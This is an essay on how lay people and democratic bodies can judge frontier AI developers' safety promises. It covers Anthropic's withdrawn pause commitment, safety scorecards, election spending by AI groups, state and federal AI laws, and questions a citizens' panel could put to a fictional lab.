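Many frontier developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the tests and precautions they will apply as their models become more capable. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, the company promised to pause development if its models' capabilities outpaced its ability to keep them safe, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*.

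In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It argued that the world could become less safe if a careful developer stopped while less careful ones carried on. Mowshowitz found the same position in the company's prospectus, which describes slowing down as something the whole industry must do together.

The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. A promise to pause unilaterally is only worth making if it holds when competitors keep going, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as competition grew. AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* quotes the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, who says the company is dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself. More charitably, its leaders may have concluded that the promise was unwise and said so. Either way,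 the episode is good evidence that Anthropic's other voluntary promises can change when keeping them would put the company at a disadvantage.

Non-experts can easily miss such a change. In September 2026, City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* described the policy as setting out when to slow development. Readers could not tell from that description that Anthropic no longer promised to pause on its own.

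### "Not a safe AI company"

*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) sets out three charges that the Center for AI Safety made to support its November 2026 statement against Anthropic. The first is that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, while presenting it to investors as an advantage. Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus supports this charge. He found that Anthropic's core plan is to achieve recursive self-improvement and that the company expects to lose to rivals otherwise. But the prospectus also warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports.

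The second charge, that Anthropic weakened its pause commitments, is accurate. *The MisAnthropic Statement* also says Anthropic did so "quietly", a claim that is harder to defend because the press covered the change.

The third is that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills, and a non-expert would struggle to settle it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, compared a leaked bill that Anthropic had drafted with the proposed Frontier Act. He thought Anthropic's bill was stronger in some ways and weaker in others, and he was unsure whether it was better than no new law, since it would have overridden so much state law.

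Even if all three charges are true, they show that Anthropic is inconsistent, not that its models are unsafe. Nate Soares, one of the signers, makes a fuller argument in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posted as So8res (2026). He is unsure whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because you could do it more safely than others, but he thinks anyone who does so must do everything in their power to change the circumstances that seem to force the choice.

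An Anthropic spokesperson defended the company in a general statement to Nolan, without replying to each charge, saying it had tried to create "a race to the top on safety". Amodei had given more specific evidence in October. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports him saying that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away firms under Chinese control. An insincere company would find a four-month delay expensive. Outsiders can check the dates, but they cannot easily check the reason, because a shortage of computing power could also delay a release.

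The two sides are partly answering different questions. Mowshowitz thinks a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". They might say that of a careful company only because it is ahead. A voter choosing between chatbots needs to know how the companies compare, but a legislator deciding whether any company should build such systems unsupervised needs to know whether the best one is good enough.

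### When the record cannot settle a dispute

Public documents help much less when a dispute is about events inside a company. Suppose Larkfield, the fictional AI lab, fires a safety researcher and says she broke its confidentiality rules. She replies that she was telling an outside evaluator about a safety problem, as her job required, and that Larkfield wants to silence her.

Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while raising a legitimate concern. To judge Larkfield's motive, an outsider would need the rule, the messages and some idea of how the company treated people who shared similar information for other reasons. A lay person without this evidence should probably leave the question open. But if the dismissed employee's colleagues become more cautious with outside evaluators, the public will find Larkfield harder to check, whatever its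 motive.

### Scorecards and grades

Few people will read a prospectus, so organisations publish scorecards that do some of the work for them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, asks independent experts to grade developers. These are its grades from July 2025 beside the scores from Wang and colleagues:

| Developer | Wang and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
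|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83 per cent | C |
| Anthropic | 80 per cent | C+ |
| Google (Google DeepMind in the institute's index) | 77 per cent | C− |
| Meta | 67 per cent | D |

The two scorecards put the same three developers at the top, but in a different order and with different marks. Wang and colleagues gave credit for published steps towards modest promises, while the institute's experts also judged whether developers were ready for far more dangerous systems. Two of the institute's leaders, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, later signed the statement against Anthropic. The institute's experts had given Anthropic the highest grade, but that grade was only a C+, so the two positions are less contradictory than they sound.

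Scorecards can diverge much more when they cover different topics. Salesforce was the only company of the 1,002 to disclose something on all nine of Just Capital's topics, which included training employees and investing in communities, but Wang and colleagues gave it 50 per cent. A reader who saw only one of these results might think Salesforce was either exceptionally open or mediocre, so it helps to check what a scorecard counts before looking at the results.

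Restaurant hygiene grades are the best-known example of a simple public grade. Los Angeles County introduced them in 1998, and restaurants had to display them. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) found that hygiene scores rose, customers responded to the grades, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20 per cent.

In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the reported health benefit of hygiene grades with better data and found that it disappeared. A large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before the grades were introduced, so illness also fell afterwards in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. Inspection scores may therefore improve without making anyone healthier. Wang and colleagues had less to go on than restaurant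 inspectors, who visit the kitchen, because they had to rely on what the companies chose to publish.

### The cost of checking

In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) used game theory to study what happens when checking is expensive. They define trust as checking less often. In their model, a user deals with the same developer for ten rounds. Some users always adopt the product without checking it, and others never adopt it. A third kind checks every round and stops using the product after finding it unsafe. The last two kinds start the same way but switch to occasional checks, one after three safe rounds in a row and the other after three unsafe ones.

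In one of their examples, a developer earns 4 from each round in which someone uses its product. Making the product safe costs 0.5 a round, and the fine for an unsafe product is 0.1. A developer whose user never checks earns 3.9 a round from an unsafe product and 3.5 from a safe one. If the user checks, the unsafe developer earns 3.9 once and then loses the customer, averaging 0.39 a round over the ten rounds. By these figures, if everyone else trusts blindly, safety is more profitable once about 11 per cent of users check. If the fine were above 0.5, safety would be more profitable even if nobody checked.

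So a small group of checkers can protect everyone else, but they alone bear the cost. Once developers behave well, users who never check do better than those who do, so checking declines and unsafe products become profitable again. In simulations with the 0.1 fine, developers became safe when checking was cheap. When each check cost 0.5, they alternated between safe and unsafe development, and at a cost of 1 most users gave up on the product while developers stayed unsafe. Safe development survived higher costs in a version where users and developers learned by trial and error, because some users kept checking.

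The model leaves out much of what makes AI developers hard to judge. In it, a check always reveals whether the product is safe, users differ only in their strategies, and regulation consists only of a fixed fine. Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore hidden information and differences in people's ability to check. Users in the model also survive an unsafe round and can leave, whereas someone who stops using Claude is still exposed if another customer uses it to attack a hospital. The result about a minority of checkers is still useful, because journalists and evaluators can be that minority if the developer loses something when they find a problem.

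### One promise in an hour

In November 2026, Amodei promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that for 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", Anthropic would not use that model in research aimed at making future models more capable. This promise is specific enough to examine, and a non-expert with an hour and a web browser could answer five questions about it.

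1. What would count as breaking it? The length is exact, but Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and when their training has ended. It may also use a new model for other work during the 14 days.

2. How much does keeping it cost? Very little, according to Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had earlier compared Amodei's plans to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50, and now thinks 85 is more accurate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits come to 84 days, and the real delay would be shorter because researchers could keep working with the previous model.

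3. Can Anthropic withdraw it? Amodei calls the wait an experiment, and the company withdrew its more demanding promise to pause in February.

4. Would outsiders notice if Anthropic broke it? Probably not from published documents, because they would have to know what its researchers were doing with an unreleased model. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators who work inside the company. The next thing to find out is whether they can see how staff use new models and publish what they find without permission.

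5. Who could stop Amodei from ending the wait early? The trust elects most of the directors, but the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and the trust's own agreement is not public.

The fourth answer is the most likely to change. If evaluators could see and report a breach, breaking the promise would damage Anthropic's reputation, and the same 14 days would be better evidence of what the company intends.

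## What should democratic oversight ask lay people to decide?

A lay person can find out in an hour online how little a developer's promise commits it to, but cannot strengthen that promise alone. Juries, elections, citizens' panels and legislatures can sometimes strengthen it. Each involves asking lay people a question, and the choice of question largely determines how much a company's character affects their answer.

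### Rules, character or expertise

James Madison made the classic case for relying on structure in *The Federalist* No. 51, a 1788 essay defending the proposed US Constitution. If men were angels, he wrote, no government would be necessary. Because officials are not angels, a constitution should give each branch the means to resist the others and a personal motive for doing so. The same reasoning applies to AI developers, because outsiders cannot verify a chief executive's motives and a rule still binds the company after that executive leaves. As the earlier calculation showed, a strong constraint also makes a mistake about motive less harmful.

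In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that people should aim to place trust well, not simply to trust more, and that this requires information they can test. Her argument supports structured oversight, but she distrusted much of what institutions call accountability. She said officials choose indicators that are easy to measure, and professionals then work to satisfy them.

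Defenders of character reply that rules cannot foresee everything, so somebody's judgment always matters. They can also cite *The Federalist* No. 57, which scholars usually attribute to Madison. It says a constitution should first find rulers with wisdom and virtue, and then take precautions to keep them virtuous. But the public does not choose the head of an AI company and cannot dismiss one. Judging character is more useful with the elected officials who appoint regulators and decide whether to block a model, because they often have a record in public office and voters can remove them.

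Others would leave the matter to experts, because it takes years of training to know whether a safety test would catch a dangerous ability. A weekend of deliberation taught participants in the wearables forum little about how language models work. But experts have interests and superiors. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the federal centre that evaluates AI models, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. This does not show that anyone changed a finding, but an evaluator may word a report differently if a political office will read it first. Expertise also cannot determine how much danger the public should accept in return for a benefit.

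Each position is strongest on a different kind of decision. Experts can measure how often a model fails, while lay people can say what failure rate is too high and ask who employs the experts. When lay people judge character, they should mostly judge people they can remove from power.

### Juries

Juries are best at deciding what happened. Lawyers can compel a company to hand over documents, both sides question the witnesses, and the jurors hear all of it. A jury is well suited to deciding whether a company knew about a failed test when it released a model, but not whether the company should build a more powerful model, which depends on other companies, future benefits and people who are not in court.

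Lawyers bring character into a trial through the stories they tell, and Cicchini and White's experiment suggests that a judge's instructions cannot reliably remove it. Asking specific questions in a fixed order may work better, as it did in Oakland, but a court that asks a narrow question first may never reach the question the public cares about.

Testifying under oath or signing a share prospectus makes it riskier to lie about a date or a test result, but adds little credibility to a claim about motives.

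### Elections

Voters choose between candidates who differ on dozens of issues, so an election result is weak evidence of their views on any one company. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports a Blue Rose Research finding that AI had risen in importance to voters more than any other issue but still ranked 29th of 39.

AI companies and investors nevertheless spent heavily on the 2026 midterms, mainly through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Stan put the total at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Jenkins reported in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (2026) that more than $20 million had also gone to state races by August, mostly from Meta and Google.

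Two networks spent the most on federal races. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Brockman, and his wife are also among its main donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic has given $40 million to a nonprofit in that network, and Amodei gave $1 million of his own. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the use of its money for elections. Even with that restriction, the gift can free other donors' money for that purpose.

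The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, had catalogued over 175 of the advertisements by August, and Jenkins reported that most did not discuss AI. Instead, they described the candidates' character. ArcaMax quoted one that praised Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat, because she "doesn't back down". Another told Utah Republicans, in President Trump's words, that Representative Celeste Maloy "will never let you down". The groups running the advertisements had names such as American Mission, which did not reveal who was paying. In November, Maloy helped to release an outline of one of the strictest AI bills yet, as her co-sponsor announced in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Utah voters would have learned more from an advertisement about her views on AI.

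Most of what voters heard about AI concerned data centres. Campaigns and outside groups spent more than $45 million on advertisements mentioning them between January and early September, according to MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026). Most of the figures below for AI groups' spending come from White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), and the New York figures come from Rogelberg.

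| Race | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | $19 million for Alex Bores, $8 million against him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1 million for Darline Graham (Stan gives $4.8 million) | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout in her primary, then $612,000 against her from a pro-regulation group | Buckhout lost in November |
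| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques in his primary | Marques lost in November |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 from Public First for Pete Ricketts in his primary | Ricketts won |

These results don't show what the public thought of either network's motives. The Republicans both networks backed faced a bad year anyway, as Democrats won control of Congress. In New York, Leading the Future attacked Bores because he had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. The winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the same law, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), and said he would not take his cues from either company. A voter who wanted regulation could have chosen either man. Lasher also had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg,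 New York City's former mayor.

The networks' victories are equally hard to interpret. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, according to a CNBC story reposted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. But a group can raise its success rate by backing candidates who are bound to win, a practice White describes among cryptocurrency groups in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026). Sledge calculated shortly before the election that only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. It may therefore affect legislators' votes more than the public's.

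Voters decide a narrower question in ballot measures. On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local measures. They could decide whether they wanted one nearby by considering its effects on power, water and land, without judging the motives of the company that would use it.

Voters can probably do most about frontier developers by asking candidates precise questions, such as whether they would make outside testing compulsory and which AI groups are paying for their campaign. General support for regulation does not separate candidates well, because almost any candidate could claim to support "guardrails". In *New Polling* by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for public oversight, 81 per cent of likely voters in states with competitive Senate races preferred guardrails on AI and 6 per cent preferred no regulation.

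### Citizens' panels

Panels of lay people are better than elections at weighing a single subject, and better than juries at questions about the future. A panel can say which uses of AI need a human's approval, or what a developer should have to prove before a release. Its members don't need to have a stake in a company's success, and they don't have to pick a winner.

Impressions of character can influence a panel through the witnesses, particularly if a company sends a likeable founder. To help with this, the panel can record its judgment after each block of evidence. The organisers' choice of briefing can also convey such impressions, and vetting by both opponents and supporters helps. A legislature or regulator should commission the panel and promise a written reply to each recommendation.

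### Legislatures

Legislators can change the rules, which makes them the only lay decision-makers who can reduce how much anyone's character matters. They can also summon witnesses and demand documents, but many hearings are still about character. In early December, members of Congress questioned Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, about whether Megaspeed had diverted Nvidia chips to China. One representative accused him of "very willful blindness", according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed him on his earlier statement that he had "counted every one" of the chips Nvidia shipped to Megaspeed. She later accused him of lying to Congress, which is also a claim about character. But unlike the accusation of blindness, her question had an answer that shipping records could confirm or refute.

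Lawmakers face the same choice with the draft AI bill that Anthropic circulated to them this autumn. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill shows business interests winning out over the company's safety concerns. A legislator can leave that dispute to others and ask which draft would make it easier to stop a dangerous release.

The evidence for the safeguards varies widely. Most of the tests used volunteers and fictional cases, and none concerned the motives of a frontier developer.

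| Safeguard | Best suited to | Tested or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Specific questions in a fixed order | Juries | Inferred from the story model and the Oakland verdict |
| Specific facts about harm and its cause | Juries | Tested: such facts narrowed the gap between judgments of a company and of a person |
| A judgment after each block of evidence | Panels | Tested on mock jurors, who stopped building a single story; that their judgments improve is inferred |
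| Balanced briefings | Panels | Tested together with discussion, on policies; inferred for motives |
| Sworn testimony | Juries and legislatures | Inferred from models of speakers who face penalties for lying |
| Internal documents | Juries and legislatures | Inferred from the trials of 2026 |
| Learning a speaker's interests from a third party, and deciding after the speaker has gone | Legislatures | Tested on people receiving advice; inferred for legislators |

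### What the laws bring into the open

All these bodies depend on evidence that companies would often prefer to keep private. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will also require frameworks, and incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

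The California statute bears directly on claims of good intent. If a large developer materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. It must also follow the framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. Had the law applied to earlier promises, a developer that abandoned a pledge would have had to publish a dated explanation. But the developer still writes the framework, so the state can more easily penalise it for breaking its own rules than for writing weak ones. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

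Three federal proposals were pending in early December 2026. Hashim and colleagues report that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. An earlier federal draft might have overridden all three state laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The White House has also obtained a voluntary agreement under which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the agreement as nonbinding.

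| Law or proposal | Evidence it would produce | What it leaves to the company's word |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Frameworks, incident reports, protected whistleblowers | Whether the framework is strict enough |
| RAISE Act, New York | Frameworks, faster incident reports | The same, and at first whether an event counts as an incident |
| SB 315, Illinois | Annual independent audits | Whatever auditors do not examine, and the period before 2028 |
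| White House accord | Outside auditors | Whether to keep them |
| FRONTIER Act (revised bill) | Tests by independent organisations | How safe is safe enough, since it sets no binding federal standards |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Independent tests, and government approval before release | Probably much of what the company does with models it has not released |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, testing models before internal or outside use | Most matters for the first 18 months |

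The definitions in these laws matter as much as the tests. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, counted a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Under that definition, the developer of a model that harmed 40 people could truthfully report no catastrophic incidents.

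In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and allied groups argued that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for mandatory independent audits and safety standards set by the government. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to that, but has only one Republican backer.

### Six questions for a citizens' panel

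Suppose a state legislature asks a citizens' panel whether Larkfield, the fictional AI lab, can be trusted to release its next model without government approval. The panel could spend a weekend on Larkfield's founder. It would do better to replace "Can this company be trusted?" with six questions:

1. What has Larkfield promised to do before releasing a model, and what happens if it does not? The panel needs the current safety framework, every earlier version, and a lawyer from the state attorney general's office.
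2. Who can stop a release against the chief executive's wishes, and who can remove that person? The company's charter, bylaws and any trust agreement should answer this.
3. What did that person know and do before the last release? The panel needs the safety committee's minutes, the dated test results, and the committee's chair as a witness.
4. What went wrong in the past year, and when did Larkfield tell anyone outside? The panel can compare the incident reports filed with the state with the company's internal log.
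5. Who chooses and pays the outside auditor, and can Larkfield stop the auditor publishing? The auditor's contract answers most of this, and the auditor can explain the rest.
6. What happens to an employee who takes a safety concern to a regulator? The panel needs the standard confidentiality agreement, and a former employee as well as a manager.

Members would record an answer to each question before moving on, and "cannot tell" would be an option. Suppose Larkfield's charter gives its safety committee a veto, so the panel's answer to the second question is reassuring. The panel then learns from the minutes that the committee received the results of the last safety test a day after the release. Because the veto could not have worked on that occasion, the panel should revise its second answer.

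The panel can now recommend a precise rule, for example that the committee must have the results a week before any release. It doesn't have to agree on whether the delay was carelessness or a trick.

Larkfield may refuse to hand over some of these papers, and a panel usually cannot force it to. A legislature with the power to demand documents should do so on the panel's behalf. Some secrecy is legitimate, since a test report might describe how to misuse the model. In that case an independent reader with security clearance could study the report and answer the panel's questions. If Larkfield refuses that as well, panel members have some reason to think the report is unflattering.

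### Gaming the questions and hiding bad faith

A company that knows the six questions can prepare for them. It can give a committee a veto but appoint friends to it, or write minutes with outside readers in mind. O'Neill made this complaint about indicators, and it may also apply to Los Angeles County's restaurant hygiene grades.

Organisers can make the questions harder to game by asking for records that people made at the time for their own use, such as the email that sent the test results to the committee. Faking those takes more people and more foresight than polishing a policy. The panel can also choose one past release at random and ask for everything about it. This would burden honest companies too, because they could not know in advance which records to keep in order.

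The other objection is that a company can obey every rule in bad faith. It might train a model just below the size a law covers, or schedule a release before a new duty takes effect. But if the rule is good, cynical obedience still gives the public most of what it wanted, just as a real veto still binds a developer that submits to it only because it has to.

The harder cases involve conduct the rules don't cover, and in those cases a pattern is better evidence of intent than a single act. One model just below a regulatory threshold may be a coincidence, but four in a row suggest a company policy. A legislator can respond by moving the threshold, without having to prove what the company intended.

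Courts cannot always avoid motive, because some laws make it relevant. SB 53's ban on misleading statements does not cover a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. Whoever hears such a case may have to consider whether an executive was sincere. They have firmer evidence on whether the statement was reasonable, because they can compare it with the test results as they stood on the day the executive made it.
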